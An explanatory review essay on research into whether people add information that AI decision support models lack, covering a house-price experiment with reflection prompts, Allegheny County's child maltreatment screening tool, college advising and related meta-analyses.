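# Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues on perceptual complementarity: can people add what an AI model cannot see?

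## The argument: people can know things the model was never given

A decision support tool is software that gives a prediction or recommendation to a person, who makes the final decision. Hospitals, schools and child welfare agencies use such tools, often in the hope that the person will add information that the software lacks. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2023), Kenneth Holstein and Maria De-Arteaga (joint first authors), with Lakshmi Tumati and Yanghuidi Cheng, tested whether people predict better when the interface reminds them which information the model lacks. In their online experiment on house prices, the reminders changed how people combined the model's prediction with the other information they had, but did not significantly improve accuracy.

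### Features the model lacks

A model predicts an outcome Y, such as the selling price of a house or a patient's risk of a bad outcome, from a set of features X. Other features, Z, also influence Y, but the model has no access to them. Machine learning researchers call Z "unobservables", which is a little misleading because the person using the model may be able to see some of these features.

Holstein and colleagues give the example of a hospital where an AI system parses long streams of data from bedside monitors, while the physician notices a change in the patient's emotional state from how the patient looks and talks. At a child maltreatment hotline, the model uses administrative records about the family, while the worker hears the call. Perceptual complementarity is the potential gain from combining a person and a model that have access to different information. A 2019 workshop abstract,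 *People and AI See Things Different*, had already described the mismatch between human and machine perception as both an opportunity and a cause of serious failures.

A missing Z can also distort the model. A hotline model is trained on the results of past investigations, which exist only for cases that workers decided to investigate. Suppose workers investigated families with a clean record only when the caller sounded frightened. The clean-record families in the training data would then be mostly the alarming ones, and the model would overestimate the risk for the others. Statistical corrections for selective sampling exist, but as Holstein and colleagues point out, they assume that the workers saw nothing relevant that the model lacks, which is false when there is perceptual complementarity.

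A potential gain becomes complementary performance only when a person and a model together do better than either does alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write this as $L_{HAI} < \min(L_H, L_{AI})$, where the three terms are the errors of the team, the person alone and the AI alone on the same cases. Computing these errors requires the true outcomes, so nobody can check for complementary performance when the decision is made. The standard is also purely relative, so a bad team meets it if the person and the AI are each worse alone.

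### Three conditions

A person's extra information can improve on the model's prediction only if three conditions all hold. Holstein and colleagues do not present them as a list, so this is a reconstruction of their argument.

1. Access: the person can observe at least some of Z.
2. Added value: that part of Z improves a prediction that already uses X.
3. Weight: the person moves the prediction by roughly the right amount.

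Added value is the easiest to overlook, because a feature can predict Y very well on its own and still add next to nothing. In two invented towns, a house costs $100,000, plus $50,000 if it is new and $40,000 if it has central heating. In each town, half the houses are new and half have central heating. The model is given only the age of the house, so heating is Z. Heating is unrelated to age in Town A, but in Town B 95% of the new houses have it and 5% of the old ones do.

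In Town A, the model does best by predicting the average price for each age, 170 for new houses and 120 for old ones, which is off by 20 every time. A buyer who adds 20 for central heating and subtracts 20 for its absence gets every price exactly right. In Town B, the averages are 188 and 102, because age correctly predicts whether a house has central heating in 19 cases out of 20. The model is off by 2 on those houses and by 38 on the rest. If the buyer makes the same adjustment of 20 in Town B, the adjusted predictions are off by 18 on every house.

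| In thousands of dollars | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Average price gap between houses with and without central heating | 40 | 85 |
| Model's average error | 20 | 3.8 |
| Average error after the buyer adjusts by 20 | 0 | 18 |

On its own, heating seems twice as informative in Town B, but it has much less to add there. A buyer could still do better than the model by making a large correction only for new houses without central heating and old houses with it. If every new house had central heating and no old one did, heating would add nothing.

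Holstein and colleagues say the buyer in Town B is double counting, which means adjusting for a feature whose signal the model already captures through correlated features. The type of heating was such a feature in their data. It predicted prices well by itself but raised the model's accuracy by only 0.80% when they included it. They could work this out because they had the data, but a feature is often unobservable because nobody recorded it, and then nobody can check how far it overlaps with X.

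A partial way round this is to test the expert instead of the feature. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) pair cases whose recorded features are nearly identical and randomly swap the experts' judgments within each pair. They repeat this many times, measuring how well each shuffled set of judgments fits the true outcomes. If the real judgments fit better than almost all of the shuffled sets, the experts must be using something relevant that is missing from the records. The team tested emergency physicians deciding whether to admit or discharge patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, and found strong evidence that they used such information, even though a standard risk score was arguably more accurate than they were.

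A person who predicts less accurately than an algorithm can still have information to add. Alur and colleagues give a stylised case in which the outcome is X + Z plus noise. The expert observes both features but registers only whether each is positive or negative, and makes a noisy guess from that. An algorithm that uses X alone can easily outperform this expert, even though the expert's guesses contain information about Z that no algorithm trained only on X could supply. The expert has access to useful extra information and adds some of it through their guesses, but weights it wrongly. For this reason, Alur and colleagues treat their test as a check on a necessary condition for complementarity, not a guarantee that a given team will achieve it.

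In a later paper, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) look for the cases where the expert's judgment is worth using. They group together cases that the algorithm cannot tell apart and check whether the expert can. Human judgment improved the predictions for some of these groups even where the algorithm was better on average, and they could identify those groups in advance.

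### What a reminder could fix

In interviews, hotline workers were uncertain which information the model had, and they wanted the interface to do more to help them work it out. This confusion could plausibly cause errors. A worker who assumes that the risk score already reflects the phone call has no reason to adjust for the call, while one who assumes that it leaves out the family's history may count that history twice. A reflection prompt, a message that names the missing features and invites the person to take them into account, is a simple way to clear up the confusion.

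But a list of missing features doesn't show how much those features add or how far to move the prediction. The buyer in Town B could read an accurate prompt about heating and still be off by 18 on every house.

Results from human-AI teams in general also give reason for caution. The most recent evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new experiments on generative AI appear. Its October 2026 run covers 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people working alone, by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.53). Only 54 of the experiments also measured the AI alone, and in those, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = -0.35, 95% confidence interval -0.52 to -0.18). The same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, found g = -0.23 for this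 second comparison. So generative AI has not made complementary performance the normal result, though results vary enormously between experiments and the new estimate shrinks to -0.20 without eight outliers.

It's less clear what these averages imply for people who have information of their own. Vaccaro and colleagues report no separate result for such experiments, and they excluded simple predictive models like the one in the house price study. Their closest evidence, which they treat as exploratory, is that teams did better when the person and the AI divided the work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 data, the combination beat the better of the two when that was the human (g = +0.46) and fell well short when it was the AI (g = -0.54). A person with a valuable Z is more likely to be the stronger of the two, but that is an inference nobody has measured across studies.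 There have also been individual successes, such as the randomised trial in child protection that Grimon and Mills report in *Better Together?* (2025). Access to a risk score built from past records cut children's injury-related hospitalisations by 21%, apparently in part by freeing workers to concentrate on the current allegation.

Getting the weight right probably takes practice with known outcomes, which most experiments don't provide. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants learned the correct answer after a case in only 10. Human–AI teams in those 10 studies did somewhat better relative to the stronger partner working alone (g = 0.12, compared with -0.17 in studies without feedback). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no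 study varied feedback experimentally. The evidence is suggestive at best, but it fits the reconstruction, because a person who never sees outcomes has little basis for judging how much an extra feature is worth.

### What counts as unobservable in 2026

When Holstein and colleagues first posted their paper in 2022, decision support models typically took their inputs from a table. Current models can also take in text, images and speech, so the hotline example is dated because a model can now process the call itself. EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that Seattle's fire department has used AI on live 911 medical calls since 2023. In Lake County, Indiana, an AI call taker handled more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*.

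It is therefore important to separate information that nobody records from information that is recorded but not given to the model. A patient's expression in a room without a camera is unrecorded, and for that kind of information the argument for relying on the person is as good as it was in 2022. In an example of recorded information from the paper, an algorithm predicts the recovery of comatose patients after cardiac arrest from their brain activity, while the physician also has a series of test results on file. Giving those results to the model is an obvious alternative to reminding the physician about them. The house price experiment also involved recorded information, since the researchers withheld columns of the dataset from the model.

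The information a model is given can also change. Celcis' *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* describes AI tools that transcribe social workers' meetings in the UK, producing text from talk that might otherwise have gone unrecorded. But a transcript leaves out tone and gesture, and a model with access to speech may not interpret everyone's speech equally well. EMS1 reports that Seattle's fire department began using AI without addressing a 2019 memo's warning that the technology could introduce bias based on accents, disabilities and race.

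ComplLLM, a method first posted in February 2026, deals with recorded text that a recommendation leaves unused. Its developers, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, include Holstein. The method effectively turns the added-value condition into a training target. A language model first lists the findings that occur in a collection of texts, such as radiology reports, and marks which ones are present in each case. A regression then estimates how the findings and an existing recommendation jointly relate to the true outcome. For each case, the researchers select the smallest set of findings that improves the decision beyond what the recommendation alone allows, and they train the language model to produce those sets. A further round of training rewards it only for findings that the text supports and that add something to the recommendation. (In the ComplLLM paper the letter Z stands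 for the recommendation, so the notation does not carry over.)

They tested ComplLLM on radiology reports alongside a vision model's reading of chest X-rays, on the moderation of toxic conversations, and on human reviews of scientific papers alongside an AI-written review. The moderation task included an experiment with 232 people. Participants who saw the conversation and a recommendation were right 49.8% of the time, and adding ComplLLM's findings raised this to 60.9%. With findings from a rival method, which selects for predictive power but ignores the recommendation, accuracy was 48.0%. This contrast is the best evidence here that choosing information for what it adds to the recommendation matters in practice, and that pointing people to the right information can help them. But the experiment didn't test perceptual complementarity, because participants saw the whole conversation in every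 condition and the recommendation came from a group of human annotators, not an AI model.

ComplLLM also needs text to analyze and known outcomes to learn from, so it can't use information that nobody writes down. It misses some recorded information too. When Guo and colleagues showed its output to two physicians, one identified a relevant fact it had missed, the patient's history of heart problems.

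## Field evidence from classrooms, a child maltreatment hotline and college advising

In Holstein's earlier research in school classrooms, students practised with AI tutoring software while teachers received live alerts about who seemed stuck or idle. The teachers checked these alerts against what they saw and heard. The software registers only what a student types and clicks, so a student who looks idle in the data may be getting help from a classmate, which the teacher can see by looking up. Workers at a child maltreatment hotline can't check a risk score this quickly. They may wait months to learn how a case turned out, and they may never learn if nobody investigates.

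### How the Allegheny tool works

Researchers have focused on a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which records 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). A call worker takes each report of possible abuse or neglect, looks up the family in the county's records and recommends whether to send an investigator. A supervisor makes the final decision. Since August 2016, call workers and supervisors have also had a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool appears to still be in use, since researchers described it in the present tense in 2026.

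Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, describe the first version of the screening tool, which combined two models. One estimated the chance that the county would remove the child from home within two years if it investigated, and the other the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if it did not. Both used county records on the family, such as past child welfare cases, criminal history and use of public mental health services. The tool turned each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, and workers saw the highest score across both models and all the children on the report. If any child scored 18 or more on the removal model, the screen displayed a "mandatory" label. A supervisor could still decide against an investigation, but had to document the reasons.

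The worker knows much that the tool's data leave out. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, report a case where the score seemed high mainly because the records included the child's father. The worker knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and the workers overrode the score. In another case the score was low, but the caller had described worrying details about a visiting relative, and the workers decided to investigate. Workers also considered why people were calling. Parents in a custody dispute sometimes report each other repeatedly, and each report can raise the score.

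### Workers' responses to wrong scores

For about its first year and a half, the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score because some database queries returned zeros, which left parts of a family's history out of the calculation. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to test whether workers follow wrong scores as readily as correct ones. For each report, they compared the score workers saw with the one they should have seen. The two were usually the same or close. The data covered 11,802 reports, from 19 months before the tool was introduced and 17 months after, and excluded those that the rules required the county to investigate.

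The workers used the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but shifted towards the high-scoring ones. Among reports that qualified for the mandatory label on a correct calculation, the investigation rate rose from 58% to 71%. Workers still overrode 34% of all the mandatory labels they saw and 43% of those that appeared by mistake, so the rate for correct labels must have been below 34%. Cheng and colleagues, who used a longer period and different exclusions, put the overall override rate at 21%, so the rate depends a lot on which reports one counts.

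The difference was larger for scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. They were about equally likely to investigate reports that should have carried the mandatory label whatever score appeared, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

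Some evidence suggests that these were good decisions. In the same 11 to 15 range, investigators accepted more than half of the under-scored families for services, compared with 15% of the others. A supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues that investigators do not see the score, so it probably didn't influence them directly. However, this comparison covers only the families whom workers chose to investigate.

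The study is also retrospective, and the fault did not affect families at random. A false zero can change a family's score only if the family had something in the records, and such families may differ in other ways that a worker would pick up from the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a randomised version would be unethical, because researchers would have to deliberately show wrong scores about real children. A "correct" score here is just what the model would have produced from the right inputs, so it can still be a poor estimate of the danger to the child.

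More importantly for perceptual complementarity, noticing a faulty score is different from using information the model cannot observe. The fault corrupted information that the model was supposed to have, and the workers could look up the correct version in the county's records. They may also have used what the caller said, but the data cannot separate the two, because a worker who ignored the caller and read the file carefully could, in principle, have produced the same pattern.

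De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to the records was a key reason for the result. Another was that the workers had learned to make these decisions before the score existed, and the researchers wondered whether later recruits would do as well. That question has become more pressing, since four of the nine call workers Kawakami and colleagues interviewed in 2021 had never done the job without the tool.

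### What workers believed about the tool's inputs

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours at the hotline observing and interviewing the nine call workers and four supervisors. They saw only 21 decisions made with the tool, so their findings rely heavily on what people told them. The interviews support the idea that workers use information the tool doesn't have. Workers said they decide whether to override a score mainly based on the details of the allegation and the social context of the call.

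But the workers knew very little about what went into the score. The county deliberately kept it from them because the tool's designers worried that workers would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. So the workers experimented by placing informal bets on what a score would be, and some ran the tool with and without a particular family member to see how much the score changed. One asked the researchers which features the tool used.

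Their guesses were often right. For example, they correctly believed that repeated reports raise the score. But they thought that larger families score higher. Each additional child lowers the score slightly, while additional parents and alleged perpetrators raise it.

Workers' beliefs about the allegation matter more here. In 2018 the county had added the broad type of allegation, such as neglect or caregiver substance abuse, to the model. Some workers knew this, but others thought the allegation had little or no effect on the score. One had just said it had none when the score rose after new allegations were added to a case. A worker who believes this may count the allegation twice, once through the score and again in their own judgment. In contrast, one worker who knew that the allegation type counted was reluctant to enter too many allegations in case they raised the score unfairly. Nobody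 measured how often either belief changed a decision.

A reflection prompt might clear up such confusion, but it would not relieve some of the other pressures on workers. An internal analytics team met monthly to discuss how often workers overrode the mandatory label, and some workers said they occasionally agreed with a high score against their own judgment. Workers also had to write an explanation when they overrode the label. They found this tedious and doubted that anyone used the explanations. An agreement rate is therefore a poor measure of trust, because a worker can notice the missing information, judge its importance correctly and still go along with the score.

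The score may also matter less in the middle of its range. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores. This fits the Allegheny data, where introducing the tool changed investigation rates most at the two ends of the scale.

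### Overrides and racial disparities

Workers who can correct a model's mistakes can also add their own prejudices. Cheng and colleagues examined this by comparing the county's actual decisions from 2016 to 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every report that scored 15 or more.

| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
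| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |

The workers more than halved the gap that the tool alone would have produced. A cutoff of 15 gives one of the largest gaps for the tool, but the workers' gap was smaller at every cutoff the researchers tried. The drop from the workers' own earlier decisions was much smaller, from 11.3 points to 9. The county says it never lets the tool decide alone, so the 20-point gap is mainly a warning about what could happen if it did.

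Cheng and colleagues attribute the reduction partly to how workers discounted scores. Workers thought the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services, and Black families have more such contact on average. Most said they did not base decisions on race, although five call workers did consider it to account for biased reporting. One supervisor described the smaller gap as an unintended outcome.

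In criminal justice, overrides have had the opposite effect. Both research teams cite Alex Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received a risk score and a recommendation. Judges overrode the recommendation for low- and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more often, which widened the racial gap further. The resulting decisions were more unequal than either the tool's recommendations or the judges' earlier decisions without it.

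Discretion can't explain both results, since the judges and the hotline workers both had it. The hotline workers also had a detailed account of the current allegation and often discussed uncertain cases with each other. This may have helped, but no study has varied these conditions to test whether it did. In Grimon and Mills's randomised trial of a similar tool in another county, it was the tool that seemed to restrain the workers. Teams with access to the score investigated low-scoring Black children less often, at rates close to those for other low-scoring children. This result calls for some caution because Black children made up only 4% of the sample.

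A smaller gap doesn't prove the decisions were better, either. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a difference in investigation rates could be justified if children in one group were at greater risk.

### Whether accuracy is the right yardstick

Cheng and colleagues report that the tool is more accurate than workers on the outcomes it was trained to predict. This comparison may not settle whether workers improve on the tool or should override it less, because they were never trying to predict those outcomes.

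The tool estimates what will happen over two years, while workers mostly ask whether a child is safe now. In one case that Cheng and colleagues observed, a family scored 20, the maximum, but the call worker still wanted to close the report. The child was already in custody, so an investigation would have achieved nothing. The worker could have been right even if the score was an accurate prediction.

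Some workers rejected screening by long-term risk. Others thought it could complement their focus on immediate safety but were confused about how to combine the two. A county official had attributed the workers' focus on the current allegation to a lack of trust in the score, but that explanation leaves out the disagreement about what the decision is for. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes a similar problem, in which caseworkers came to distrust algorithmic systems whose task no longer matched their practice.

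The target also has a technical flaw. The county can rarely remove a child without first investigating the family, so the decision to investigate affects the outcome used to evaluate it. When the tool and the workers disagree, nobody observes what would have happened under the other choice. Cheng and colleagues say this may distort their estimate of the tool's accuracy.

The objection is convincing, but if workers can answer every bad result by saying that they had a different goal, no override can ever count as a mistake. Judging overrides therefore requires an outcome that matters to everyone and that neither the tool nor the workers produce. Grimon and Mills come closest to using one, because they used hospital records.

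In Grimon and Mills's trial of 4,681 reports, giving teams a score reduced injuries without changing the overall investigation rate, even though the score used only records the teams could already look up. Teams with the score did not investigate more of the high-scoring children either. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers considered how much an investigation would help a child, as well as how much danger the child was in. The workers' notes partly support this, since teams with the score seemed to pay more attention to family structure and recent changes in the family's circumstances.

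This is much better evidence than a comparison of prediction accuracy. It still doesn't isolate the value of the workers' extra information, because an arm with the algorithm alone was legally and practically impossible. Grimon and Mills had to estimate how the algorithm alone would have done, and they conclude that it would probably have done worse than the workers with the score.

Recorded outcomes don't always capture a person's goals, so Holstein's group has turned to measuring how people reason. Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023), in *Training Towards Critical Use*, define "critical use" as the ability to weigh an AI prediction against knowledge that only the person has. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes the group's earlier design work on training for Allegheny's workers, which preceded this idea.

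A randomised online experiment tested the training with novices in child maltreatment screening. It gave them accelerated practice at making decisions with AI predictions, without the stakes of a real case. With practice, the novices came to disagree with the AI in patterns that resembled those of experienced workers. Their written explanations showed that they used the case narratives, which the AI model did not have, to learn when to rely on its predictions.

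So people can learn this way of working fairly quickly, at least in a simulation, but whether they should depends on how good the experienced workers are. If those workers give too much weight to a vivid allegation, novices who come to resemble them will have learned the same error. The training result cannot rule this out, because it compares novices' judgments with experts' judgments, not with what happened to the children.

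### College advisors with information their algorithm lacks

Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, looked more directly for people's use of information that a model cannot see. They studied a randomised trial at Georgia State University in which 520 students received intensive advising and 517 received standard advising. In the intensive programme, specially trained advisors reviewed students' degree plans and had software that flagged students at risk. After four years, students in the intensive programme had a grade point average 0.16 higher than the other group's and had earned six more credits. After six years, their graduation rate was 7% higher.

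These results are for the whole programme, so they don't show what the advisors contributed. But the five advisors had kept records of 5,269 meetings, ticking off what they did from a list of 20 interventions, such as correcting a student's schedule or suggesting career counselling. Schechtman and colleagues adapted the test that Alur and colleagues had applied to emergency physicians. They asked whether an intervention was still related to a student's later grades or persistence in college after accounting for the features available to an algorithm.

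Five interventions passed at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. From this, the researchers estimate that the advisors "plausibly" targeted about two thirds of their interventions using information that the algorithm lacked.

That word is important because advisors try to change outcomes, not just predict them. If advisors sent students to tutoring at random and the tutoring worked, those students would do better than others with the same records. Tutoring would then pass the test even though the advisors had used no extra information. Schechtman and colleagues therefore treat the test as only a necessary condition. They also prove that observational data alone cannot establish expert targeting, which they define as requiring that the intervention works, that it works better for some students than for others, and that advisors direct it accordingly. The software's original risk scores were also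 unavailable, so the researchers had to work from students' recorded features rather than from what advisors saw on the screen.

Advisors left 1,888 written comments, mentioning things like money trouble, personal circumstances and career goals, which would be hard to find in a transcript. The advisors probably had relevant extra information and often acted on it. It is less clear how much this helped. None of the ten other institutions in the same trial saw a significant benefit from the programme.

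## The house price experiment

House sales are easier to study than hotline decisions because every sale has a recorded price and researchers can choose which facts to give the model. Holstein and colleagues used sales records from Ames, Iowa. They chose house prices mainly because many people know something about them, and because websites such as Zillow already show automatic estimates. They recruited 664 US adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and through Facebook groups and Nextdoor.

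### The houses, the model and the prompts

Each participant guessed the prices of 24 houses with a model's prediction on the screen. For the 12 houses in the training phase, they saw the actual price after each guess, next to their own figure and the model's. They got no feedback on the 12 houses in the test phase. Everyone saw the same houses in random order, and nobody knew which town the houses were in or when they had sold. Participants earned $6, plus another $6 if they finished in the most accurate 10%.

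The eight features on the screen were the year the house was built, the type of heating, the numbers of full and half bathrooms, whether the driveway was paved, the zoning, and ratings of the house's overall condition and of its material and finish. The model was a linear regression, which predicts a price from a weighted sum of features. The researchers withheld full bathrooms, heating, and material and finish from it because these three predicted prices best on their own. With the remaining five features, the model's accuracy was 69.77%, against 80.63% for a version with all eight. The paper doesn't define accuracy, but it is probably the share of the variation in prices that the model explains. Adding the material rating raised accuracy by 6.23 points, and adding full bathrooms raised it by a further 4.64. These two gains account for the whole difference, so heating added essentially nothing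 once the model had the other two features.

The paper's sample house was built in 2004 and has gas heating, two full bathrooms, an overall condition of 5 out of 10 and a material rating of 8. The model predicted $197,859 without data on the bathrooms, the heating or the material rating. A participant who realised this might reasonably guess higher, since 8 is a good rating. It's harder to say how much higher, because the model used the year built, so its prediction may already include part of the premium for a good finish.

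If every house had needed an upward correction, people could have beaten the model by always guessing higher. The researchers therefore chose the houses so that, in each phase, adding the three features would raise the model's prediction for half and lower it for the other half.

They randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions:

- **No prompts.** Participants saw the features and the prediction, with no word about what the model lacked.
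- **Initial prompt.** At the start of training, a message named the three features the model lacked. It never appeared again.
- **Initial and real-time prompts.** Participants got the same initial message. Then, for all 24 houses, the screen also highlighted the three features in yellow, stated that the model did not have them and suggested taking this into consideration.

The experiment used two kinds of prompt to try to separate the effect of knowing about the gaps from the effect of thinking about them at each decision. The separation isn't perfect, because the continuous prompts also meant people didn't need to remember the list.

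### How people combined the information

One regression estimates how strongly participants' guesses moved with the model's prediction and with each of the three withheld features, and whether this differed between conditions. Without prompts, guesses rose by 0.38 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in the model's prediction, other things being equal. The weights on bathrooms and material were 0.25 and 0.22, while the weight on heating was not clearly different from zero.

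People found the two useful features without help. One participant who saw no prompts described guessing higher than the model when the ratings were above 6 and lower otherwise. Across all conditions, 80% of participants mentioned at least one withheld feature when they explained their approach. Bathrooms came up in 62% of answers, material in 51% and heating in 4%.

The conditions differed most in how well the regression could reproduce the guesses. Its mean squared error was 42% lower with continuous prompts than with no prompts. Holstein and colleagues split the participants by how much time they said they had spent browsing homes for sale, and found that the more experienced ones accounted for the entire drop. The table gives the square roots of the errors, in dollars.

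| Typical gap between actual guesses and the regression's | No prompts | Initial prompt | Initial and real-time prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | $86,300 | $87,400 | $65,500 |
| Less experienced | $59,900 | $66,800 | $67,300 |
| More experienced | $133,900 | $135,600 | $60,800 |

Holstein and colleagues think that experienced participants tended to distrust the model and work out prices themselves, and that continuous prompts led them to combine its prediction with the features it lacked. Some written answers fit this explanation. An experienced participant who got only the initial prompt said the predictions were no help, "especially since they were missing information". Another, who got continuous prompts, assumed that the model treated the missing features as average and adjusted its prediction from there.

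The numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The paper reports no significance test for the fall. The experienced group made 2,064 test guesses, 12 per person, so it had 172 people, or about 57 per condition. Squared errors are also very sensitive to extreme guesses. If three experienced people in the no-prompts condition had each mistakenly entered $2,000,000 for a $200,000 house, those three guesses would account for almost the whole difference in that group. There is no evidence that this happened, but Holstein and colleagues don't report removing extreme guesses or checking whether the result holds without them.

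The error is also hard to interpret, because much of it is disagreement between people about the same house. Everyone saw the same 12 test houses with the same predictions, so the regression gives one fitted price per house for everyone in a condition. A fall in the error could mean that experienced people made fewer wild guesses, without putting more weight on the model or on the features it lacked. Among experienced participants, continuous prompts did not significantly change any of the four estimated weights, and the weight on the model was slightly lower (by 0.043, with a standard error of 0.125). With so few people, though, the experiment could have missed a real change.

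With continuous prompts, the weight that less experienced participants gave the material rating rose significantly, from 0.22 to 0.31. The prompts were supposed to produce this kind of change, because the material rating was the most informative of the withheld features. However, this was the only significant result among the eight tests of changed weights in that group, and the regression as a whole fit their guesses less well than it did without prompts.

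Holstein and colleagues write that prompts nudged less experienced people to try using heating during training, but the appendix seems to show the opposite. These participants gave heating a weight of 0.146 without prompts, about 0.05 with the initial prompt (a change of -0.093) and about 0.04 with continuous prompts (a change of -0.102). Using heating less would be an improvement, since it added almost no useful information to the model's prediction. But 10 of the 12 training houses had the same type of heating, so the estimates depend on how people reacted to the other two houses, which may have stood out for other reasons.

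### Accuracy

Participants did better than the model in every condition. On average, their guesses were $17,841 closer to the true price than the model's predictions (p < 0.001).

| | No prompts | Initial prompt | Initial and real-time prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much closer than the model | $17,466 | $15,560 | $20,226 |

A second regression compares the size of people's errors between conditions, allowing for differences in how hard the houses are to price. Neither kind of prompt was significantly better than none, but that doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit. The average error was $2,760 lower with continuous prompts than without prompts, and the printed standard error implies a 95% interval from roughly $6,000 lower to $700 higher. The largest difference was between the two kinds of prompt, at $4,666 in favour of continuous prompts, but the paper doesn't report a test of it.

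Complementary performance also requires people using the model to do better than people working alone. The experiment can't show whether they did, because no group priced the houses without the model. People who saw all eight features and got feedback on 12 houses might have done just as well without the model's predictions.

An earlier experiment that influenced this one did include such a group. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 1,250 people to price New York apartments, 252 of them without a model. On typical apartments, people with a model were more accurate than people without one, but less accurate than the model itself. Some of those with a model saw eight features while the model used only two. But a model that used all eight was hardly more accurate, so the other six had little to add. In Ames, the withheld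 features were worth 11 points of accuracy, and people did beat the model. The contrast fits the added-value condition, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

Another way to get the missing baseline is to ask everyone for a guess before showing them the prediction. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, with 421 people and the same Ames data. Seeing an AI prediction reduced people's errors by about six percentage points. In this study, though, the model rather than the people had the information advantage, because the researchers disguised two features, including material and finish, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", which the model could use but people could not interpret. Their result makes it plausible that the prediction also helped in Holstein's experiment, where the model was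 weaker and people had practised with feedback.

### Whether the initial prompt did harm

The initial prompt appeared to make less experienced people slightly worse, raising their error by 0.035 standard deviations (standard error 0.018). The paper marks this as significant at the 5% level, but the result is borderline because the rounded estimate is less than twice its rounded standard error. It was also the only one of six comparisons in the table to reach significance.

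The standard error is probably too small. Each person made 12 test guesses, and someone who tends to guess high will do so repeatedly. The reported regressions allow for differences between houses but not between people, so they treat 7,968 guesses by 664 people as 7,968 separate pieces of evidence about the prompts. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues allowed for differences between participants, as did Guo, Wu and colleagues, who also used a method that gives extreme guesses less influence.

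Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, explain that the adjustment matters when researchers assign whole clusters to a treatment. Here each cluster is one person's set of guesses. Under a textbook formula they reproduce, the variance in this experiment would grow by a factor of roughly 1 + 12ρ, where ρ is the correlation between errors made by the same person. If ρ were only 0.1, the standard error would rise from 0.018 to about 0.027, and an effect of 0.035 would no longer be close to significant. The main result wouldn't change, because a larger standard error can't make a non-significant difference significant.

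Holstein and colleagues suggest that the harm, if real, came from algorithm aversion, relying on a model less than its accuracy warrants. People told once that the model lacked important information may have lost trust in it without learning how to use it better. On this account, the continuous prompts limited people's scepticism to the three features concerned, so they still benefited from the rest of the prediction.

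The term "algorithm aversion" comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). In one of their studies, people played admissions officers and forecast how well business students had done. Some first saw how a statistical model performed on 15 students. All then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. Across the paper's five studies, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had watched it outperform a human. In the house price experiment, everyone saw the model make mistakes during training, so this cause of aversion was present in every condition, and any aversion caused by the initial prompt would have been in addition to it.

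If the prompt had reduced trust in the model, less experienced people should have given the model's prediction less weight. Their weight on it fell by only 0.024 from 0.374, with a standard error of 0.045. During training, when the prompt was fresh, the weight was if anything higher than without prompts (by 0.064, standard error 0.034). Their guesses in the test phase did rise overall, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Perhaps people heard that the model ignored bathrooms and quality, assumed that its predictions were too low, and raised their guesses. Since half the houses needed a downward correction, this would have made their errors larger. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the estimates better than a loss of trust does.

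A regression weight is an indirect measure of trust. *What is Human in Judgment?*, a 2026 comparison of the general public with a US Military Academy sample, takes a more direct measure by counting how often people reject correct advice. The rate was about 45% in both groups. But agreeing less with a model can be right when people have information it lacks. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had people predict hiring decisions with an AI's recommendation, then gave them an extra feature and told them that the AI lacked it. Among those who did not see the AI's reasoning, agreement with the AI fell from 88.7% to 77.3%, while accuracy rose by about 18 percentage points.

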